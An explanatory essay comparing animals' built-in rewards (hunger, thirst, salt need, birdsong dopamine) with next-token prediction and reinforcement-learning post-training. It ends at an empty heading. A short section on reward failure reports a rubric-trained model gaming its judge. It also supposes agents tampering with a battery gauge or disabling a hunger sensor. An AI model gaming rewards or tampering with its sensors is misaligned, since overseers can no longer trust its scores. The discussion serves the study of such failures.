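# Built-in reward signals for learning systems, compared with next-token prediction

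## Training signals, rewards and next-token prediction

A built-in reward marks an outcome as good or bad under a rule that evolution or a designer fixed before learning began. Animals have many such rewards. Food tastes good to a hungry animal and warmth feels good to a cold one, and an essay on neuroscience and AI in the magazine Asterisk adds play, exploration, mimicry and social bonding. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have only one objective during pretraining, the first stage of their training. They learn to give high probability to the next piece of text, given the text before it.

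The essay's author argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive the learning. So researchers still need to find out what built-in rewards do for an animal, how anyone could specify them for a machine, what they would add to a system that has already learned from text, and how they go wrong.

### The next-token loss

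A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the simplified example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for". It assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training compares these numbers with the token that actually comes next. The loss, a measure of error that training lowers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

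loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 1.39 when it is 0.25. Each further halving adds 0.69, so a token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand has a loss of 6.91. Developers average the loss over long stretches of text and adjust the model's weights in small steps to reduce that average. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. After each prediction, the training procedure feeds in the actual token instead of the model's guess, so during training the model always predicts from real text.

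The loss depends only on that probability. If a model gives the next word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the text is an accurate medical leaflet, a hoax, a letter of condolence or a threat. Developers apply their own preferences at this stage by choosing the text. Jurafsky and Martin describe filters that favour documents resembling Wikipedia and books and that remove toxic material. The results are mixed because toxicity filters also flag harmless text in minority dialects.

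Next-token prediction is a simple objective, but a model can learn a great deal from it. A model has to learn some arithmetic to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and some literary history to finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It learns unwelcome patterns in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin note that if "The professor said that" usually continues with "he", the model may learn to link professors with men.

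Next-token prediction favors true statements only as far as truth makes text predictable. False continuations can become more probable than correct ones when the correct fact is rare or when writers express it inconsistently, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model which fits its training text well should still produce some errors, even if that text contains none. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, and each person has 364 wrong dates for the one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least a fifth. A model that always answered "I don't know"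 would avoid these errors, but its loss would be high because it would predict text very poorly.

### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number representing how good the outcome was. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions or, if it is a language model, its words. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find it by trying. Its current actions can also change which rewards are available later.

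A very short reward function can determine almost everything about the result. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. It gets better and better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and better and better at losing if the signs are swapped. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

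Loss and reward are closely related mathematically. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites next-token training as reinforcement learning in which choosing one token is a complete episode. The weight updates are the same as in ordinary next-token training if the model receives a reward of 1/p for the token that actually follows, where p is the probability it gave that token. The reward is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.25. Every other token earns 0, whether it is a near-synonym of the right word or complete nonsense.

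Pretraining is in this sense a narrow kind of reward learning. The reward depends only on whether the model's choice matches existing text, and that choice does not affect which word comes next in the corpus. By contrast, an animal changes its next situation when it eats or runs away.

Because actions have later consequences, an agent needs to estimate more than the immediate reward. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Most versions multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), usually between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent pursues only the next reward when γ = 0 and becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 that is ten steps further away counts for about 0.35 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 when γ = 0.99.

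The agent improves its value function by checking each estimate against what happens one step later. The gap is the reward prediction error:

reward prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the situation the agent was in, and V(next) is the value of the situation it has reached. Suppose that r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both values are 5. The agent expected 5 but got a reward of 1 and a new situation worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, for a total of 5.5, so the error is 0.5. Because the error is positive, learning raises V(now) by a fraction of it. With a fraction of 0.1, V(now) rises from 5 to 5.05. If the same thing keeps happening while V(next) stays at 5, V(now) climbs towards 5.5 and the error shrinks towards zero. If the reward then fails to arrive, the error is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, and V(now) falls.

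The error can also be positive when there is no reward. If r = 0 and the agent moves from a situation worth 5 to one worth 8, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Such errors spread value backwards from rewards to the events that predict them. Some dopamine neurons respond in a pattern that closely parallels this formula.

Many algorithms attach values to actions instead of situations. One is Q-learning, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, use for simulated animals. Q(now, action) estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking an action in the present situation, and after each step the agent computes

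new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × [r + γ × best Q(next)]

where α (alpha) is the learning rate. Collecting the terms gives

new Q = old Q + α × [r + γ × best Q(next) − old Q]

The bracket is the reward prediction error again, with the value of the best available action in place of V(next).

### Fitness, reward and learned value

None of these formulas specifies where r comes from. Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given, and Singh and colleagues looked for its origin in evolution. Their account depends on distinguishing fitness, reward and value, which people tend to conflate when they talk about what an animal "wants".

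Evolution selects for fitness, which is success in leaving offspring. For example, ancestors who sought out sugar, a source of energy, tended to leave more descendants. The body rewards the taste of sugar rather than the number of descendants, which it cannot measure. A person who lives near a good bakery then comes to value that bakery and the street that leads to it, although no gene refers to either.

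Each of these can change without the others. An artificial sweetener delivers the reward with almost no energy. When a bakery changes hands and its pastries get worse, it keeps its value for a regular customer at first. A few disappointing pastries then lower that value, because each one produces a negative prediction error.

Evolution could not simply have made reproduction the reward because, according to the Asterisk essay, that signal would come far too late to shape behaviour early in life, and an animal cannot learn from its own death. Intermediate rewards arrive in time. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function, for a given learner and range of environments, as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. The reward itself need not resemble fitness. They hypothesise that reward functions capture regularities that hold across all the environments in the range,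 while value functions capture what holds only in the individual's own environment. For example, the reward function would capture the fact that sugar carries energy, and the value function would capture the location of a particular bakery.

They also argue that an animal's own brain generates its reward signal. Sugar, for example, is a chemical, and the brain produces the reward for eating it. On this view, the rewards for exploring or playing are no more mysterious than the reward for eating. Machine-learning researchers call a reward intrinsic when a system computes it for itself, with no score from an outside task. Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards as built in from the start of life, citing a large body of evidence that animals do not explore or play merely because they have learned to associate these activities with food or other bodily needs.

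### What post-training adds

The phrase "one objective" describes only the pretraining of a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on post-training, warn that a model trained only to predict the next word has limits, though researchers disagree about how deep those limits go. During post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. They usually begin with instruction tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to examples of instructions with good responses. They then add rewards, which come from several sources.

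One source of reward is human preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. Companies usually repeat this process, updating the preference data and the reward models. This kind of reward is less fixed than a taste for sugar, because the reward model is a learned estimate that developers keep revising.

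Written principles can replace some of the human judgement. In the original version of this method at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a model first criticised and revised its own responses using a list of principles. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model, rather than people, judged which output was less harmful. By January 2026 the list had grown into a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which it was using at various stages of training. Claude now produces training data from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses. According to the *Claude Opus 5 system card* from July 2026, Anthropic aimed post-training at the values in the constitution and still pays people to select preferred responses.

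In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests, and the result determines the reward. *PaperGym* (2026) describes these verifiable rewards as the dominant method of post-training for reasoning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that they are reliable where they apply, but they need outcomes that a program can check. Reward models cover far more kinds of task, but they require collecting preferences and are hard to inspect. For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model grades each criterion separately and combines the grades into a single reward. The result depends heavily on the quality of the grader, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even with a perfect grader, developers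 would still have to decide what to reward and by how much.

Right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, which is still more than the 0 for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that this kind of scoring, which most benchmarks use, explains why confident falsehoods survive post-training.

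*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which a reward improves a model that has already learned from text. The model receives a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Three quarters of the training texts give only the answer, while the rest multiply the numbers one at a time and show every intermediate product. The direct answer is extremely hard for neural networks to learn, but the worked version is easy. After pretraining on millions of sequences, a model that always picked its most probable next token gave short answers and was right about half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, accuracy rose quickly and the answers grew longer.

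When the pretrained model samples tokens from its probabilities, it writes worked answers 25% of the time, and these are always correct. The other 75% are short answers, half of which are correct. Overall, 62.5% of answers are correct, and 40% of the correct ones are worked answers. If each round of training uses only the model's correct answers, the share of worked answers rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%, even though the reward function contains nothing about length or method.

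Here, the reward amplified a rare behaviour that pretraining had already made possible. Tsilivis and colleagues built this into the set-up by assuming that the training text contains some correct worked examples. They found the same pattern in Llama models on common mathematical benchmarks, though again with a mixture of short and long solutions that they had prepared. The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks for which the training text contains no good examples.

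### Two ways for a reward to fail

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case from training with rubrics. On research questions, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons. But among the answers the judge preferred, the trained model met a criterion against redundancy at most 1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. The trained model's answers also covered more of the relevant content. One judge model rated this as worth the extra length and another did not, so the severity of the failure depends partly on which model is judging.

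Wording the rule carefully is not enough by itself. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it can take effect only when something detects the lie.

Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for reaching its charging dock, and every dock in the training building stands under a green lamp. The robot may learn to head for green lamps, and it would still behave perfectly in training. In a building with green exit signs, it would park under a sign until its battery ran down. The reward function was correct throughout and would give the robot no reward for parking there, whereas a system that games its specification keeps receiving full reward.

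## Hunger, thirst and salt: rewards that track bodily needs

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, whereas AlphaZero gets the same +1 for every win. A hungry mouse will work hard for a pellet that it would ignore after a meal. The reward function for food therefore needs two inputs, the food and the current state of the body, and the brain has to measure both.

### How the brain measures need

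The brain measures the body's state largely in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. The vagus nerve carries signals from the gut to part of the brainstem, which relays them to the hypothalamus. Some of the nerve's fibres respond to how full the stomach is and others to nutrients in the small intestine, and these two kinds of signal seem to reach separate groups of brainstem cells, according to *Brain nutrient sensing*. *Peptide Hormones in Appetite Regulation* describes how hormones released by the gut during a meal also act on the vagus nerve, producing signals that reach the brainstem within minutes and help to end the meal.

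Slower signals travel in the blood. The hormone leptin reflects how much fat the body has stored, and ghrelin rises with hunger. Both act on a part of the hypothalamus. *Emerging Role of Taste Receptors, Entero-Endocrine Cells in Type 2 Diabetes* explains that one group of neurons there promotes eating and an opposing group suppresses it. The neurons that promote eating are called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make, and they become much more active when an animal goes without food. Thirst has its own neurons, some of which are in the subfornical organ. This structure lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain, so the neurons there can directly sense how concentrated the blood is.

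These neurons respond before the body's need is met. Swallowed water reduces thirst through sensors in the gut before the body has absorbed it, according to *From sensation to regulation*. AgRP neurons respond even sooner, and nearly stop firing within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite.

### What hunger and thirst neurons do

AgRP neurons stop firing before a meal, so it was unclear how they could make an animal eat it. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested whether the earlier firing was enough to cause eating. They used well-fed mice whose AgRP neurons fire in response to light from an implanted optical fibre. They stimulated the neurons for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after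 a night without food.

Even one minute of stimulation raised food intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off after about 30 minutes of stimulation, and a half-hour wait before the food arrived weakened it only modestly. In another test, stimulated mice pressed a lever for food pellets an average of 223 times, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing.

Hunger outlasts the activity of the neurons that cause it, but thirst did not, at least in this experiment. Mice with water in front of them licked 508 times on average while light stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 times without the light. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking.

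Researchers disagree about why a meal is rewarding to an animal with active hunger neurons. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided the activation of their AgRP neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant and that food is rewarding because it stops the activity. Chen and colleagues argue that the activity is positively reinforcing and makes food itself more rewarding. The 2021 review *Obesity* suggests that the activity may be pleasant when food is available and unpleasant when it is not.

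The case for relief is stronger for thirst. In a Stanford study, mice pressed a lever just to pause the stimulation of their thirst neurons. *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, from Neuroscience News, presents the study as support for a relief theory. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* likewise argues that animals drink to end an unpleasant signal.

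A designer copying these rewards into a machine could make food more rewarding when the agent is hungry, or could penalize the agent for every moment of hunger. Both rules encourage a hungry agent to eat, but the second also gives it a reason to avoid becoming hungry and to disable its hunger sensor.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Bodily need can affect learning only if it influences the signals the brain learns from. The best-known candidate for such a signal is dopamine, which midbrain neurons release in many other brain areas. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists recorded from these neurons while monkeys received juice, and found that the neurons' firing resembled the reward prediction error.

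If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the first, unexpected drops produce an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts juice, the burst comes at the light. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and no burst. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and firing drops below its normal rate when the juice was due. *Reward-Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues) describes this as the dominant theory of what dopamine does in the brain circuits that select actions.

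Hunger and thirst change the size of these dopamine responses. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. After a night without food, the mice correctly completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, the figures were almost exactly reversed. In thirsty mice, the dopamine response peaked at 8.4 standard deviations above baseline for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, the peaks were 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. When the researchers activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice, the response to the food tone grew, but the response to the water tone did not.

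A need for salt can reverse the dopamine response to its taste. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty solution lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline under normal conditions. In rats short of sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen for sugar.

These results fit the prediction-error theory if hunger raises the reward that a mouse expects from food, but they also fit a rival theory. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, a property they call incentive salience or "wanting", and that it produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. A hungry mouse should want food more, so a larger response to the food tone doesn't show which theory is right.

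In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), Grove, Gray and colleagues gave thirsty mice a water bottle for five minutes. About 22% of the recorded dopamine neurons responded while the mice licked. A second wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons roughly ten minutes after the mice started to drink, when the bottle was gone and the water was entering the blood. A salty drink that dehydrates the body produced the first response but not the second. The mice could learn to prefer one of two fluids purely because it rehydrated them, but not if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice drank.

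This is good evidence that dopamine contributes to learning, because by then there was nothing left to approach or drink. But the signal lasted about half an hour after an infusion of water into the stomach, and it followed the concentration of the blood, so it does not look much like the brief, one-step error in the formula.

Researchers also disagree about how many error signals there are. The standard theory uses a single error signal for every kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that received different amounts of juice and banana. One neuron's firing fell below baseline in response to the sign for a large piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. In 13 neurons, the response depended significantly on the kind of reward as well as its value. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many such neurons.

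Mamaligas and colleagues found less specialisation. In their mice, 62% of dopamine neurons responded to both tones during thirst and 72% during hunger. But Grove and colleagues found largely separate groups responding to water and to nutrients after the animal had swallowed them. Many of the same neurons may respond to cues for either reward, while separate groups respond later, when the brain detects how the food or drink has affected the body.

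### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for the reward itself. They describe the body as a list of variables, such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has a set point, the level that the body defends. Drive is the overall distance from the set points:

drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

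Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

For a single variable with a set point of 10, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes drive the squared distance from 10. In this example, a meal raises the variable by 2.

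| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth five times as much at level 4 as at level 8, and at level 10 it is a punishment.

Needs can also compete. Suppose the animal's food level is 8 and its water is 3 below the set point. Drive is now the square root of 2⁴ + 3⁴, or about 9.85, and the meal lowers it only to 9. The reward is 0.85 instead of 4, so thirst has made the food less attractive without a separate rule about priorities. Animals show this competition. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

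Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. Each reward is a difference between two drives, so when the rewards are added up, most of the terms combine and leave

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent cannot change its starting drive, so when the discount factor γ is below 1, it can increase the left side only by reducing the total drive on the right.

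For example, if γ is 0.9 and an agent starts at level 4, moving to 8 and then to 10 earns it 32 + 0.9 × 4 = 35.6. Starving down to 2 first and then jumping to 10 earns it −28 + 0.9 × 64 = 29.6. Without discounting, both routes would earn 36, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the dangerous one. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as one reason animals should discount future rewards.

The model also explains why animals act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a signal came before each daily alcohol injection, the drop shrank over eight days as the rats learned to produce heat in advance. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, the early response is rewarding because it prevents a larger deviation later.

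A meal takes a long time to change the body, so the model assumes that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do. This would explain why, in an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight into the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of artificial sweeteners such as saccharin. The slow dopamine signals that Grove and colleagues found could help correct these estimates afterwards.

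The estimate can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a bonus to its reward, regardless of the animal's need. If the bonus in the example above is 8, a meal at level 10 gives a reward of −4 + 8 = 4, so the animal keeps eating. At level 12, the next meal would give −12 + 8 = −4, so it stops. The animal behaves exactly as if its set point had moved from 10 to 12.

eLife rejected Keramati and Gutkin's paper, then accepted it after an appeal and published the reviews alongside it. Two of the three reviewers objected to the model's free parameters, which include n, m and the discount factor. One argued that ad hoc parameters undermine any claim that the model shows what is optimal. The other questioned whether the theory could be falsified and wrote that the quantitative results appeared to be "produced purely by fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". Keramati and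 Gutkin responded by adding five testable predictions, including that a large enough helping of something an animal needs should become unpleasant.

The parameters matter a great deal. If m were 1, thirst would not affect the reward for food. A reviewer in the second round also pointed out that the proof depends on the definition of drive. The algebra works for any measure of drive that reaches zero at the set point, so it cannot show that brains use this particular measure. The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, which leaves out novelty and company.

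### The salt experiment

A sudden need for salt shows what kind of learning these rewards require. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so researchers can create a need that the animals have never felt before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, did this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author of 1998 was Terry Robinson.)

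A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rat received the liquids regardless of what it did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

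The researchers then injected two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the researchers repeated the test after the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

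A stored value cannot explain why the rats approached the salt lever during the test. No liquid arrived, so each presentation had a reward of 0. If training had left the lever with a value of −5, a learning rate of 0.1 would move that value to −4.5, then to −4.05, and so on towards zero, but never above it. In any case, the rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, before they could have learned anything new.

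Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have remembered that the lever predicted the taste of salt, as well as how bad it had been. That memory is not enough, because every intense salty taste the rats remembered was disgusting. Something had to give the predicted taste a new value that suited the new state of the body.

A reward function like Keramati and Gutkin's could do so. If the lever predicts 2 units of sodium, the formula gives a reward of −4 for a rat at its set point of 10 and 20 for a rat at level 4. The rat has to learn that the lever means salt, but evolution has already made salt rewarding when the body lacks sodium. Some researchers see this as one case of a broader division between a part of the brain that learns and a part that steers it.

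Millidge and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism. The brain could learn a separate value for each kind of reward and multiply each one by the current need for it:

V = need₁ × V₁ + need₂ × V₂ + …

If the rat has learned that the lever is worth 1 on the salt scale, changing the weight for salt from −1 to +1 reverses the total at once, without the brain having to imagine the outcome. Millidge and colleagues consider this an advantage because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily state. But a separate salt scale has to exist before the animal ever needs salt, so this explanation too relies on something built in.

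Rats do not show the same flexibility in every task. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats learned to perform an action for salt. When these rats became short of sodium, they did not perform the action more until they had tasted salt while deficient. In Robinson and Berridge's own experiment, training with the sugar lever may also have made the rats readier to find a lever attractive, although the lever that predicted nothing gained no appeal.

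### Artificial agents with set points

Next-token prediction has no counterpart to satiety, because the loss for a given probability stays the same however many times the model has already predicted that word. Many reward functions for artificial agents also have no upper limit. An agent that earns 1 for each unit of food has a reason to gather food forever. Under the squared-distance rule, by contrast, an agent already at its set point would receive −4 for the next meal, −12 for the one after that and −20 for a third.

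Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent of this kind that had not yet learned which actions would help. It started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it stayed within 40 units of the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units, and the average settled at the set point.

The simulation was a response to a reviewer's objection that an animal cannot learn from a body temperature of 45°C because it would not survive. The agents avoided extreme states because they kept returning to familiar ones and had already learned which direction was punishing. This protects an agent only if its early exploration stays within the fatal limit. More recent work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, combines the same idea with deep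 learning to model how animals feed over long periods.

A set-point reward depends only on what the agent measures, so a robot rewarded for keeping its battery reading at 80% could earn the reward by tampering with the gauge.

In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested whether language models can keep to set points that they know only from instructions. The models made long series of simple decisions, and in some tasks they had to keep one or more quantities near a target. They often did well at first, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In other runs they began to ignore the targets, pushed a single quantity ever higher, and usually did not recover. The problem was worst when the models had to balance several goals. Newer models may do better. The tested models had not been trained with a reward that fell when they overshot the targets, so their failures are weak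 evidence about how well such a reward would work.

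## Songbird practice: rewards for meeting an internal standard

A young male zebra finch practises for weeks to learn a song that brings it no food, water or warmth. Only male zebra finches sing, and each copies an adult, usually its father. In Vice's *The neurochemical feedback loop that keeps birds in tune*, neuroscientist Jesse Goldberg explains that once a young finch has heard the song, it will babble and sing for three months, even alone in a cage, until it produces an imitation.

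Birdsong is the best-studied case of a reward for achievement. Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives no reward for singing, because singing doesn't move any bodily variable towards a set point. The reward seems to come from the bird's own brain when a note gets closer to the song it remembers.

### How a finch learns its song

A young finch first listens to its tutor and forms a memory of the song. In *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, researchers cut one of the inputs to HVC, a brain region that helps time the song. Cutting it before a bird had learned from a tutor disrupted the copying, but cutting it afterwards did not. The bird apparently needs this input to form the memory but not to practise from it.

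When the bird starts to sing, its attempts vary. Another brain region, LMAN, adds exploratory variation to the notes, according to *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong*.

The brain then has to compare each attempt with the memory. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found a likely site for this comparison, a region that receives signals from auditory areas and connects to the midbrain's dopamine neurons. Birds with damage to this region learned poorly. Its neurons responded quickly to disruptive sounds while a bird was singing, but not when the bird was silent.

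Some of those dopamine neurons release dopamine in Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that the bird needs to learn its song. In the usual account, a rise in dopamine there makes the bird more likely to repeat the version it just sang, and a fall makes it less likely.

Suppose a bird remembers a note at 700 hertz but usually sings it at 650, and the reward is minus the distance from 700. The bird expects a reward of −50. An attempt at 670 gets −30, a prediction error of +20, while an attempt at 630 gets −70, an error of −20. The bird therefore learns to sing higher. Once it usually sings 660, it expects −40, so the same attempt at 670 produces an error of only +10.

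### Distorting what a bird hears

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) tested the dopamine step by making birds hear mistakes they had not made. While a finch sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one chosen syllable in about 44% of songs, selected at random. The researchers recorded 125 midbrain neurons in 26 birds.

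Seventeen of the 125 neurons responded to the errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75%, starting about 58 milliseconds after the distortion began. When the distortion did not come, the same neurons fired 77% more at the point in the song where it would have been. The researchers could confirm that 14 of the 125 neurons connected to Area X, and 13 of those 14 responded to the errors.

The rise after a normal syllable suggests that the neurons compare each attempt with what the bird has come to expect. To test this, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time in ten birds. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.51 for the first syllable and 0.80 for the second. Clean versions should then produce prediction errors of 0.49 and 0.20. Firing rose by 67% and 22%, which fits this pattern well. Distorted versions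 should produce errors of −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by nearly the same amount for both, 59% and 63%. In mammals, too, the firing of dopamine neurons tends to differ only slightly between small and large disappointments.

When the researchers played recordings of the same songs to birds that weren't singing, the neurons responded the same way to distorted and clean versions. This suggests that the neurons weren't simply reacting to an unpleasant noise. The distortions could also change the song. On days when the computer distorted only low-pitched versions of a syllable, birds sang it higher, and on days when it distorted high-pitched versions, they sang it lower.

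### Dopamine during natural learning

These errors were artificial, but in March 2025 two teams published recordings from young finches that were learning normally. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) kept each bird alone in a soundproof room and used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the song region of its basal ganglia. A machine-learning model estimated the bird's age from the sound of each syllable, and a syllable that sounded older than usual counted as a good attempt.

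Dopamine rose whenever a bird sang, and rose more when it sang well for its age, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025). In her thesis, *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (2024), Qi found more dopamine during the top-scoring tenth of attempts than during the bottom-scoring tenth. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor slowed learning without reducing the amount of singing. Blocking acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, also slowed learning, but only dopamine varied with song quality.

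The other team, led by Vikram Gadagkar at Columbia University, found that dopamine rose during successful attempts and fell during unsuccessful ones (Simons Foundation, *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning*, 2025). The two results may be compatible if a poor attempt produces a smaller rise than the bird's usual one.

Dopamine may not track song quality alone. Qi's thesis also reports more dopamine during longer and louder syllables, so part of the signal could reflect how vigorously a bird sings. Briefly's *Author Correction* explains that the journal later corrected two graphs in the published paper because some duration and loudness values had been matched with the wrong dopamine recordings. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* also suggests that dopamine plays a role in both effort and error correction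 in a related species, the Bengalese finch.

The signal also moves earlier as learning proceeds, as the burst did in Schultz's monkeys. This is further evidence that it works like a prediction error. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found the shift across 7,029 song renditions by five finches between 63 and 91 days old. Early on, dopamine tended to peak near the end of the song, which lasts about a second in adults. As the song matured, the peak moved towards the beginning.

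Xiao and Roberts then used light to suppress dopamine release in Area X for a tenth of a second per song in 17 adult birds. The song deteriorated in 7 of the 10 birds whose dopamine was suppressed near the start or end of the song, but in only 1 of the 7 whose dopamine was suppressed in the middle. Some birds eventually lost nearly all their learned syllables, and the damage often grew after the suppression stopped. Boosting dopamine near the start or end had no detectable effect in five other birds. An ordinary reward signal should change behaviour whether it is boosted or suppressed, so the dopamine released at these points may help preserve the learned sequence instead of scoring it.

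### Singing to a female

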